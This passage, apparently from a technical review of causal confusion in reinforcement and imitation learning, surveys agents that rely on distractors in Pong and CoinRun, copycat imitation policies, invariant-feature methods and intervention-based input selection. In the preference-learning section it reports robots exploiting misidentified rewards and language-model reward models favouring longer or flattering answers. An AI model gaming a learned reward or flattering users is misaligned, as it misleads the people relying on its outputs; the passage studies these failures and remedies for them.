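The opponent's paddle is a causal object, since it can block the agent's shots. But its position doesn't affect where the agent must move to meet an approaching ball, so the agents were using a causal object for the wrong purpose. When the readable agent was trained without the opponent in its input, it played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It could no longer aim away from the opponent, but it won points with steep shots that are hard to return.

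Delfosse and colleagues trained their agents for 20 million frames, and longer training might remove the habit. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents trained for 200 million frames. In Pong, they kept the opponent visible but made it stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. This should make the game easier, if anything, so greater difficulty can't explain a lower score. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

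| Training algorithm | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game in parallel, is the exception. It was weaker than most in the normal game, but its score barely changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its parallel data collection and smoother updates may have helped. Its network may also have mattered, but the comparison with PPO can't settle this because they describe the PPO agent's network as standard in the main text and as IMPALA-style in the appendix.

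Writing the game's rules as equations doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, searched for equations that reproduce how the values in Pong's memory change. The search produced an equation in which the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed, which is true in most frames. It selected this equation because it is simpler than the actual rule, which is that the opponent moves up or down depending on whether the ball is above or below it. One remedy Dillies and colleagues propose is to intervene by changing the ball's speed and checking how the opponent's movement responds.

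### Copying an expert

Agents can also learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict each action from what was visible at the time. The network can learn to treat an effect of the expert's actions as their cause.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the light is a good predictor of the next action. A network that relies on it will brake only if the light is already on. If the researchers cover the dashboard, the same kind of network has to watch for pedestrians instead, and it drives better with less information.

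The room example shows why ordinary testing misses this mistake. Suppose an expert waits 20 steps for the guard to move away and then walks 10 steps to the door, while a display on the wall shows the previous action. After the first step, copying the display gives the right answer on 28 of the remaining 29 steps, or 97%, failing only when the expert starts to walk. Testing on new recordings of the same expert would give the same high score, but an agent that copied the display would wait forever when acting on its own.

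De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one condition, the network also saw the previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical. All the policies predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never reached the same performance. In Pong, the network that saw the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

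They found the same pattern in earlier results from Dequan Wang's team, who trained networks to drive in a realistic video game. Some of the networks also received a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

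These figures fit the explanation well, although they don't show directly that the network was reading its previous action from the car's past positions.

The proposed fix is to test which inputs the policy should use. A state with n separate variables allows 2ⁿ choices of which ones the policy receives. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act under any of these choices by hiding random sets of variables during training. They then ran the network with different sets hidden, recorded the returns, and used linear regression to estimate how much each variable helped. Regression avoids having to test every choice, and the 30 variables they used for Pong allow more than a billion. On the two control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to identify the true causes. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

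The method needs each variable to stand for one thing. Mixing the variables of one control task together lowered the return from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 in a version that asked the expert for the right action instead of using returns. That version didn't work at all in the Atari games.

Later work treats the previous action as the main distractor. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that see several past observations and can infer the expert's last action from them. Because the method targets this one known distractor, it can learn from recordings alone, without the agent acting during training.

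*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treat the brake light as a case of hidden confounding. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light, and the same hazard keeps the driver braking a moment later. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to guide the network's training.

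### Learning the reward from preferences

The reward was correct in CoinRun and Pong, so the problem was in the policy. When researchers cannot write down a suitable reward, they often train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The reward model can also depend on distractors, and an agent that maximises the learned reward will then pursue them.

The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two recorded behaviours, the model gives the probability that someone prefers B as

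P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots. They generated the preferences from a known true reward so they could check what each reward model had missed. After training each model on 52,326 comparisons, they tested it on new ones. They also trained one set of robots with the learned reward and another with the true reward.

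| Task | New comparisons judged correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots failed because they maximised the wrong reward, not because they lacked training. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a score of 45.0 and the good one only 3.4.

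The robot arm in that task folded up and spun. The true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the effort used, but the arm's speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm on the recorded behaviours, where speeds were moderate. But an agent maximising the learned reward can spin the arm so much faster than in the recordings that the speed term outweighs everything else. Performance improved dramatically when Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse the robot did.

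Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because the feature that misled it was causal. Let d be the spoon's front-to-back position relative to the mouth, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The part of the true reward that depends on d behaves like −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Almost all the recorded spoons approached from the front, where −|d| equals d. A reward model that learned d would therefore match the recordings almost perfectly, but its reward would keep rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head, and the robot did move its spoon that way. Deleting d would not have fixed this, because the robot needs to know where the mouth is.

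Hiding causal features can also make a reward model rely on irrelevant ones. When Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs in the feeding task, the model gave more weight to an irrelevant joint angle, and success fell from 97% with all causal features included to 4%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the missing information harmed the reward model rather than the policy.

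The same problem affects language models trained on human preferences. A reward model may give higher scores to longer answers, or to answers that flatter the user, even when they are no better. Earlier remedies mostly required developers to name the misleading feature in advance. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement by splitting the reward model's internal representation of each answer into causal and non-causal parts.

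Only the causal part feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits how much information it can carry. A decoder rebuilds the original representation from both parts, so that no content is lost between them. Another small network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part alone, while the main network is trained to make this as hard as possible. In tests on mathematics and dialogue, Yang and colleagues found that the method gave more accurate reward models, better language models after training, and less sensitivity to length and flattery.

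However, this training objective does not distinguish a cause from a correlate that predicts preferences equally well. If people in the data always preferred longer answers, length would help predict their choices, and the method would push information about length from the non-causal part towards the causal part. The penalty on the causal part may discard features that predict preferences only weakly, which would explain the good results. It would not help with a feature like the spoon's position, which predicts the reward almost perfectly in the data but is misleading elsewhere.

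### Limited capacity and training

Tien and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger reward models, even though a larger network can represent more complicated rules and so might rely less on crude substitutes. With the largest dataset, the feeding robot improved steadily as its reward model grew, but the reaching robot improved at first and then got worse than it had been with the smallest model. With the smallest dataset, larger models tended to do worse.

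To see why, they compared a smaller and a larger reward model with the true reward, using a distance between reward functions called EPIC. On states like those in the training data, the larger model was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.210, against 0.233 for the smaller model). On the states the trained policies visited, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). The extra capacity had helped the model fit the training data but made it generalise less well beyond them.

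More training helps only if the data contain cases where relying on the right object leads to different results than relying on the wrong one. Such cases are rare in Pong, where the paddle and the ball almost always move together, and the standard CoinRun levels have none. But in some of the imitation tasks, more demonstrations eventually made up for the misleading extra input.

Capacity matters in a different way when a model has to compress an image and then reconstruct it. The model is usually judged by the error summed over all pixels, regardless of what the agent needs. Suppose an image of the room has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. The key covers 10 of them, and the lamp changes the brightness of 3,500 when it blinks. If each affected pixel contributes the same error, leaving out the lamp adds 350 times as much error as leaving out the key. A model that can keep only one of the two will keep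 the lamp, and a policy that sees only the compressed version can't react to the key.

De Haan and colleagues used a model of this kind to compress Atari frames, with 30 numbers per frame for Pong and 50 for one of the other games. They chose these sizes by checking how good the reconstructions looked. Policies trained on the compressed frames scored somewhat lower than those trained directly on the images, even without the misleading number on the screen. This could be because the compression lost information, or because it was fixed before the policy was trained. Training the representation to predict rewards or values instead of pixels would make it more likely to keep the key.

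### Testing what a policy depends on

Researchers often check whether a policy depends on irrelevant objects by using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Some methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Others blur a region or cover an object and measure the difference, or display the network's attention weights. A more direct test is to change the state of the game, for example by moving an object, and observe what the agent does. If its action changes, the policy responds to the object, whether or not the object is causal.

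Saliency maps can disagree with tests that change the scene. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made a saliency map of the critic that highlighted both the coin and the end wall, although adding or removing the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to show that the agents were tracking everything that mattered. The agents did use the opponent's paddle, but the maps could not show that they used it to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues discovered this only by reading the decision tree and hiding the opponent.

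Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already warned against reading too much into such maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about how agents behave. These 11 papers made 46 such claims, only three of which had any further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues also tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often break a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball bounce around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and this has been taken as evidence that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, a tunnel in a different place should also be highlighted. The researchers used a version of the game with an editable state to shift the bricks sideways, and also mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlighting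 did not follow the tunnel. This undermines the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but doesn't show what it was responding to instead.

Saliency maps are hard to interpret partly because blurring or recolouring pixels can produce images that the game would never generate, and a network's response to such an image may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using the maps to form hypotheses and testing them by changing the game's state. The maps are easier to interpret when each input is a named quantity instead of a pixel. In the feeding task, for example, Tien and colleagues could see that the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth.

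Changing the game can also mislead. The agent never saw an invisible opponent in training, so its score might drop because the image is unfamiliar. Making the opponent stand still is a better test because every object looks normal. Atrey and colleagues also warn about interventions that change more than intended. If someone moves the key to the far side of the guard and the agent hesitates, it may be responding to the key's position or to the guard now in its way. Moving the key to a spot equally far from the agent and the guard would be a cleaner test.

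## Why relying on causes should help when the scene changes, and when it does not

The agents in CoinRun and Pong failed when researchers changed something that the agents should not have relied on. A policy that relies only on causal objects avoids this kind of failure. Under the right conditions, its expected return is exactly the same in the old scene and the new one.

### The argument and its premises

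As before, write the state as (x, y), with the causal objects in x and everything else in y. The argument has three premises:

- The causal objects start and behave the same way in training and testing. The starting probabilities d(x₀), the transitions P(x′ | x, a) and the reward R(x, a, x′) are the same in both, and none of them depends on y.
- The two scenes differ only in y.
- The policy reads x and nothing else, so its action probabilities are π(a | x).

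The probability that the causal objects and the agent's actions follow a particular course is then

d(x₀) · π(a₀ | x₀) · P(x₁ | x₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · …

None of these factors contains y, so every course of events has the same probability and rewards in testing as in training, and the expected return is the same. If the policy also took y as an input, its factors would be π(a | x, y), and a change in y could alter any of its actions.

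The earlier proof that an agent can ignore y was about the best policy for a single task. This argument applies to any policy, but it shows only that the return stays the same, not that the return is high. An agent that never moves, for example, keeps its return of zero.

The first premise is plausible because the parts of a scene often work separately. Replacing the lamp, for example, does not affect the lock. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an environment as a collection of autonomous mechanisms. In *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note that a statistical model describes one probability distribution, whereas a causal model describes one for each possible intervention. They also warn that the benefits depend on the quality of the assumptions.

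Some statements of the argument leave out its premises. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) write that a policy based solely on causal predictors is "inherently robust to distribution shifts". Their example is a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to associate blue sky with safety. Clouds would not affect the driving of a car that ignored the sky, but it could still skid on ice, because ice changes P(x′ | x, a).

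### A lamp that is right 95% of the time

Suppose the guard is equally likely to stand at the near end or the far end of the room, and the agent has to cross once, at the other end. A blurred camera view of the guard indicates the correct end 90% of the time. The lamp indicates the correct end 95% of the time in training, but only 50% of the time in the test room, where someone has disconnected it from the timer. Errors in the view and the lamp are independent.

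| Camera view | Lamp | Share of training episodes | Share of test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 45% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 45% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

When the lamp and the view agree, the agent should go to the end they indicate. When they conflict in training, the lamp gives odds of 19 to 1 for one end and the view gives odds of 9 to 1 for the other. The combined odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the lamp, so the lamp is right in 68% of conflicts. The best policy in training always follows the lamp and ignores the view. It succeeds 95% of the time in training but 50% in the test room, while a policy that follows the view succeeds 90% of the time in both.

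More data or a better learning algorithm would not help, because following the lamp is the best policy in the training room. In CoinRun, by contrast, the training data did not favour the wrong policy.

The lamp is worth following because the agent's view of the guard is blurred. If the agent gets three independent glimpses of the guard, each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. The best training policy now follows the lamp when the glimpses split two to one, and otherwise follows the glimpses. It succeeds 98.55% of the time in training and 86.4% in the test room. With better perception, ignoring the lamp lowers training success by 1.35 percentage points instead of 5, and the best training policy's success falls by about 12 points in the test room instead of 45.

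### The price paid in training

With a single glimpse, the causal policy's success rate is 5 percentage points lower than that of the policy that follows the lamp in rooms where the lamp works. If the lamp is disconnected in a fraction m of future rooms, the policy that follows it has an average success rate of 0.95 − 0.45m, which is above the causal policy's 0.90 as long as m is below one in nine. The causal policy makes sense if lamp failures are common or have serious consequences, or if nobody knows how common they will be.

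In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) analyse this trade-off for contextual bandits, tasks with one decision per round. They judge a policy by its worst case, the lowest expected reward it gets in any environment (version of the task). They call a set of features invariant if, under a policy that uses only those features, the features predict the reward in the same way in every environment.

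They prove that the best policy based on invariant features also has the best worst-case performance of any policy, provided the environments differ strongly enough. Roughly, there must be environments where the unstable features carry no information about the hidden variables, such as a room with a disconnected lamp. If the differences are milder, using unstable features can be better in every environment. For example, if the lamp's accuracy always stays between 91% and 99%, following the lamp beats following the view, which is 90% accurate, in every room.

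Relying on an unstable feature can also be worse than having no information. In an example from Saengkyongam and colleagues, a hidden variable U raises the reward of action 0 and lowers the reward of action 1. The agent sees a feature equal to γU plus noise, where γ is 1 in training and −1 in testing. It learns to take action 0 when the feature is positive, which is usually the wrong choice in testing.

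If the agent can see everything relevant, ordinary training on data pooled from all the training environments provably gives the best worst-case performance, without any causal method. The proof assumes that the training data cover all combinations of feature values. CoinRun's standard levels did not cover them all, so the proof does not contradict the CoinRun results, even though the coin was in plain view.

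### Learning from several environments

Data from one room can't show whether the lamp will remain reliable, but comparing rooms can help. Suppose the lamp is right 99% of the time in one training room and 91% in another, while the view is right 90% of the time in both. Ordinary training on the pooled data still produces a policy that follows the lamp, because the lamp is more accurate than the view in each room and averages 95%. However, a learner that accepts only features with the same accuracy in every room would reject the lamp and keep the view. About 200 crossings in each room would usually be enough to detect the 8-point difference in the lamp's accuracy, which is then nearly four times its standard error.

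Peters and colleagues introduced this idea, called invariant causal prediction, for ordinary prediction problems in 2016. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applied it to reinforcement learning. In a block MDP, all environments share the same underlying states, rules and rewards, and differ only in what the agent observes. Each observation can come from only one state, so the agent could in principle always work out the state from what it observes.

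Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent can safely keep only the reward's causal ancestors, which are the variables found by tracing back from the reward. In their example, CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the return also requires the velocities of both the cart and the pole.

Tracing back from the reward to its causes normally requires a known causal graph. Zhang and colleagues instead use data labelled by environment, applying invariant causal prediction first to the reward and then to each cause they find. This method assumes linear relationships, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it is impractical for images. For those, they train one network to extract a representation shared across environments and others to extract what is specific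 to each environment. The shared representation has to predict the reward and, together with the specific one, the next observation. They also train a classifier to identify the environment from the shared representation, and train the shared network to make this as hard as possible.

The classifier could cause problems if the causal objects differ between training rooms. Suppose the guard stands at the far end more often in one room than in another. The guard's position is then a clue to which room the agent is in, so hiding information about the room also hides some information about where the guard is.

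One of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, in which the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, closely resembles the lamp example. They added noise to one part of the true state and gave the agent an extra input that was a noise-free multiple of that part. The multiplier was 1 or 2 in training and 3 in testing. Their method lost much less return in testing than an ordinary agent trained on the pooled data. The ordinary agent failed even when they left out the noise, so it used the misleading input even when that input had no advantage over the true state.

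Comparing training environments can reveal a distractor only if it differs between them. If the same poster hangs in the same place in every training room, the agent can't tell from the data that the poster is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues prove that a representation containing such a feature can be valid in every training environment and still fail when the feature changes in testing.

### Re-estimating what has changed

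Looking for stable features doesn't help when the new room has a slippery floor, because the agent needs to know how slippery it is. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, model such changes explicitly. Each environment gets a short list of numbers θ, which stay fixed while the agent is there:

next state = f(state, action, θₛ, noise)

observation = g(state, θₒ, noise)

reward = h(state, action, θᵣ, noise)

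The functions f, g and h are the same in every environment. Huang and colleagues fit this model to data from several training environments and learn which variables affect which others. They then trace back from the reward to find the state variables and the parts of θ that the policy needs. The policy never needs θₒ, because repainting the room doesn't change the best action in any state. However, θₒ can still help to infer the state from an image.

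The agent trains a single policy that takes the relevant parts of θ as inputs. In a new environment, it collects a small sample, estimates θ while keeping everything else fixed, and acts without further training. For example, θ might be the chance that the agent slips on any given step. If it slips on 10 of its first 50 steps, it estimates θ at 20%, with a standard error of about 6 points. A policy trained on floors with different values of θ has already learned how much extra time to allow for crossing.

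In one test, Huang and colleagues set CartPole's gravity outside the training range and gave the agent 50 samples. It scored 508 on average, compared with 205 for a fixed policy trained on the pooled data and 694 for an agent trained entirely under the new gravity. Estimating θ therefore closed about 60% of the gap between the other two.

The model keeps any influence that exists in at least one training environment, and θ can switch it off in the others. If a narrow doorway in one of ten training rooms lets the ball block the way, the ball remains an input to the policy in all ten. But if none of the rooms has such a doorway, the agent has no data to learn that the ball can block the way.

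### When the premises fail

Suppose an agent trains only in rooms with wide doorways and learns to ignore the ball, which is irrelevant there. In a new room with a narrow doorway, the ball blocks the way in 20% of episodes. The agent walks into it each time, so its success rate falls by 20 points. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it requires the environments to differ only in things that are not causal ancestors of the reward.

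A policy can also depend on the right objects and still fail because the rules have changed. Suppose crossing takes four steps, and the agent has learned to set off when the guard is six steps away. If the guard now moves twice as fast, he arrives in three steps and catches the agent every time.

Some changes in the rules matter less than others. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) contrasts reversed controls, which can be catastrophic if the agent misses the change, with a change in mass that a robust controller can handle. It also proves that leaving mass out of the agent's representation can give a tighter bound on the variance of the learning signal, which can make training more stable.

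Retraining the policy for a new reward, such as one for kicking the ball into a corner, will help little if the representation it receives still leaves out the ball. Situations with the ball in different places will look identical to the policy. The agent therefore needs access to the full observation, even if its current policy uses only part of it. Huang and colleagues cover some changes of reward, such as versions of Pong in which the points depend on where the ball hits the paddle, but these versions differ only by a scaling factor in a formula that the training environments share.

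Ignoring a non-causal object can also be a mistake when the scene does not change, as with the lamp that reveals a hidden guard. An agent that ignores the lamp earns the same return in training and testing, as the argument predicts, but that return is lower than it needs to be.

The premise that the policy reads only x is hard to satisfy when an agent uses a camera, because the agent has to estimate x from the whole image. A new object can disturb this estimate without affecting anything else in the room. If the glare from a second lamp reduces the accuracy of the guard view from 90% to 70%, the causal policy's success rate also falls to 70%. The argument therefore also requires the estimate of x to have the same errors in both scenes.

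If the glare hides the guard completely, a policy that sees only a single image can at best guess whether he is there. Suppose crossing at the near end has a value of 1 if the guard is away and 0 if he is there, and both are equally likely. Any single estimate between 0 and 1 is wrong by 0.5 on average. Zhang and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind when different states can produce the same observation. Training the perception network on scenes with many distractors might reduce such errors, but choosing the right inputs for the policy would not.

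### Too much invariance

Methods that learn stable features usually penalize anything that differs between training environments, and this penalty can be too strong. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, measured the effect in image classification. Their images came from domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and they tested the network on a domain left out of training. They also measured how well a classifier could identify an image's training domain from the network's representation.

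| Weight of the penalty | Training domain identified correctly | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

A mild penalty helped a little. The strongest one removed most of the information about the domain, but also most of what the network needed to recognise the object. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if a representation must be exactly invariant, adding training domains can never increase how much information the best representation contains about the right answer. They therefore require invariance only within groups of similar domains.

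That experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, but the same problem could arise in the room. If some training rooms have narrow doorways and others have wide ones, the ball's position affects the reward only in the rooms with narrow doorways. A method that tests the ball alone would reject it as unstable, even though it is causal in those rooms. The method would find a stable relationship only if it tested the ball together with the width of the doorway. Huang and colleagues argue for modelling changes on similar grounds, noting that the part common to all environments may shrink as their number grows.

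Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, give a similar warning about camera-equipped robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A background pattern may be a distractor in one setting and part of the task in another, so strong invariance could hide information the robot needs. In their simulated tests without visual changes, however, invariance barely affected performance. Their robot policy succeeded 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a version trained on the same augmented data without the invariance objectives. A rival model reached 95.3%, but it differs in other ways, so that gap is weak evidence of any harm from invariance.

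Limiting a policy's complexity is a cruder way to stop it from relying on details of its training environment. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent trained on 20 environments in a row. A stronger penalty on complexity made the agent's performance drop less at each switch, but also reduced the reward it earned within each environment. The smaller drops are partly misleading, because heavily penalised agents learned so slowly that they were often still improving at the switch.

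A complexity penalty also doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. In the room with the blurred camera, following the lamp is as simple as following the view and earns more reward in training, so the agent would still follow the lamp under the penalty.

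## Finding influences from actions and between objects

An agent can most directly establish how its actions influence objects, because it can choose those actions at random, regardless of what the objects are doing. Influences between objects are harder to establish. The agent cannot rewire the lamp to see whether the guard would still come and go, and to observe the key's effect on the door, it has to bring that effect about or wait for it to happen.

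### Randomising the actions

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, propose Interventional Boundary Discovery, a method for finding which of an agent's inputs its actions can change. An input here is a single number, such as the ball's horizontal position. It lies within the agent's influence if setting some action from outside changes the probabilities of its later values. The method has five steps:

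1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps in which the actions follow smooth waves and respond weakly to the state.
2. Run another 80 from the same starting conditions, with every action drawn uniformly at random.
3. For each episode and input, work out how far the input moves on average over 1 step, 5 steps and 10 steps. The longer gaps catch effects that take time to arrive.
4. For each input and gap, compare the two sets of 80 averages with a t-test. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the actions had no effect.
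5. Correct for the number of tests and keep the inputs that pass.

The result is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that the agent multiplies its inputs by. The procedure takes 32,000 steps in total, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the mask.

Without the correction, 50 distractors and a cut-off of 0.05 would let through 2.5 distractors on average at each gap. The method therefore multiplies each input's smallest p-value by three, because it tests three gaps, and then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure sorts the d inputs from smallest to largest p-value and compares the first with 0.05/d, the second with 2 × 0.05/d, and so on. It keeps every input up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. As long as the p-values don't depend on each other in certain ways, distractors make up at most 5% of the kept inputs on average. Distractors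 that imitate real inputs could break that condition, but a stricter correction that allows any dependence between the p-values gave equally accurate masks.

In the room, the agent's position and the ball's path would differ between the two sets of episodes, while the guard and the lamp would behave the same in both, so the mask would keep the ball and remove the guard. It might keep or remove the door. If random actions open the door in 2% of episodes, it opens in one or two of the 80, which is too few for the test to detect a difference.

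Liu and colleagues assume that someone can safely override the agent's actions, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real robot. They also assume that the causal structure stays fixed during the test and that every influence shows up in the average movements. The last assumption fails if an action raises an input's level without changing how much it fluctuates. When they added six such inputs to each of three tasks, the standard test found at most 7% of them. A version that also compared average levels found them all, but lost at most a few points of precision where no such inputs existed.

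### Why correlation picks the wrong input

A simpler approach would be to record the agent and keep the inputs that correlate with its actions. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which this fails. In the room, it could arise if the recordings show an expert who hears the hidden timer and kicks the ball harder when the timer ticks louder, while the lamp also shines brighter. With C for the loudness, the equations are:

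kick = C + noise

ball's next movement = β · kick + noise

lamp = C + noise

Suppose C and the noise in the ball's movement each have a variance of 1, the noise in the kick and the noise in the lamp each have a variance of 0.1, and β = 1. The kicks then have a correlation of 0.91 with the lamp and 0.72 with the ball's movement, so ranking inputs by correlation puts the lamp first. If the agent kicks at random, the timer no longer affects the kicks, so they are no longer correlated with the lamp, but the ball still moves when kicked.

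### Returns and accuracy with up to 100 distractors

Liu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, adding 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the robot's own readings. Some distractors fluctuated independently, some imitated the statistics of real readings, and some drifted over the episode, as rewards often do. They trained agents for 300,000 steps with no mask, with the learned mask, or with a mask that kept exactly the original readings. Returns on these tasks range from 0 to 1,000.

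| Task (real inputs) | Distractors | No mask | Learned mask | True mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacher_hard (6) | 6 | 748 | 939 | 925 |
| reacher_hard (6) | 50 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| reacher_hard (6) | 100 | 8 | 907 | 925 |
| cheetah_run (17) | 50 | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| walker_walk (24) | 50 | 902 | 792 | 785 |
| walker_walk (24) | 100 | 414 | 842 | 785 |
| finger_spin (9) | 50 | 365 | 587 | 775 |

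The damage depended more on the ratio of distractors to real inputs than on the number of distractors. The walker, with 24 real inputs, coped with 50 distractors, while the reacher, with six real inputs, failed completely. By Liu and colleagues' count, the learned mask did as well as the true one in 11 of 12 settings. One of the 11 is a hopping task where even the true mask scored 6, so it provides little evidence about masks.

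Methods that chose inputs from passive recordings often did worse than using no mask. Liu and colleagues gave these methods the number of real inputs to help them, but a method that must choose exactly that many loses a real input for every distractor it admits. On reacher_hard with 50 distractors, a method based on inverse dynamics picked four of the six real inputs and two distractors, and the return fell to 28. Liu and colleagues blame the two distractors, but the two missing real inputs could explain the failure just as well.

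They also built the confounder into three of the tasks. A hidden process could disturb the agent's actions, drive 12 extra distractors, or do both. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of its chosen inputs that are real with the share of real inputs it chose. A perfect score is 1. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another.

| The hidden process affects | Interventional Boundary Discovery | Inverse dynamics | Mutual information |
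|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.919 |
| actions only | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.724 |
| distractors only | 0.949 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| both | 0.949 | 0.733 | 0.403 |

With both links in place, mutual information included an average of 8.5 of the 12 confounded distractors. Confounding doesn't explain all of its decline, since disturbing the actions alone had already lowered its score to 0.724. The disturbance did not affect Interventional Boundary Discovery, as the theory predicts. Liu and colleagues did not train agents on these masks, so the effect on returns is unknown.

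### Predicting the action from its effects

Inverse dynamics means predicting an action from observations made before and after it. To tell whether the agent kicked a ball, a network has to represent the ball, but representing a lamp doesn't help. If the network can pass on only a little information about each image, it should leave out the lamp.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, define a class of tasks where this reasoning can be made exact. In an exogenous block MDP, the hidden state has an endogenous part s, which the agent can influence, and an exogenous part e, which changes by itself and never affects s:

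p(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(e′ | e)

As in any block MDP, each observation can come from only one hidden state, here a pair (s, e). In the paper's example, an agent walks along a path by a pond. The agent's position is s, and the ducks, the ripples and the sunlight are part of e.

If the agent chooses its actions by a policy π(a | s), Bayes' rule gives the probability that it took action a between two observations:

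P(a | s, e, s′, e′) = π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) p(e′ | e) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, b) p(e′ | e)

The factor p(e′ | e) appears in every term and cancels, so the ducks don't help predict the action. But this works only if the policy ignores e. If an expert listens to the timer, the policy is π(a | s, e), and e does help predict the action. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires data from a policy that does not depend on e, such as random actions. The confounded test above broke this requirement by training the inverse-dynamics network on the disturbed actions. Its score of 0.733 shows the danger of using such recordings, but not how inverse dynamics would have performed on the randomised episodes.

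Predicting the action behind each single step can also discard too much information. In a circular corridor with nine places, numbered 0 to 8, an agent can step left or right. A network could label the places A, B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C and still predict every action, since going from A to B is always a step to the right and going from A to C is always a step to the left. But places 0, 3 and 6 would then be indistinguishable, even if only one of them had a door.

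The remedy is to predict the first action from observations several steps apart. From place 6, an agent that arrives at 0 after three steps must have started to the right, and one that arrives at 3 must have started to the left. The network now needs different labels for 0 and 3. Lamb and colleagues call their version AC-State. It minimises

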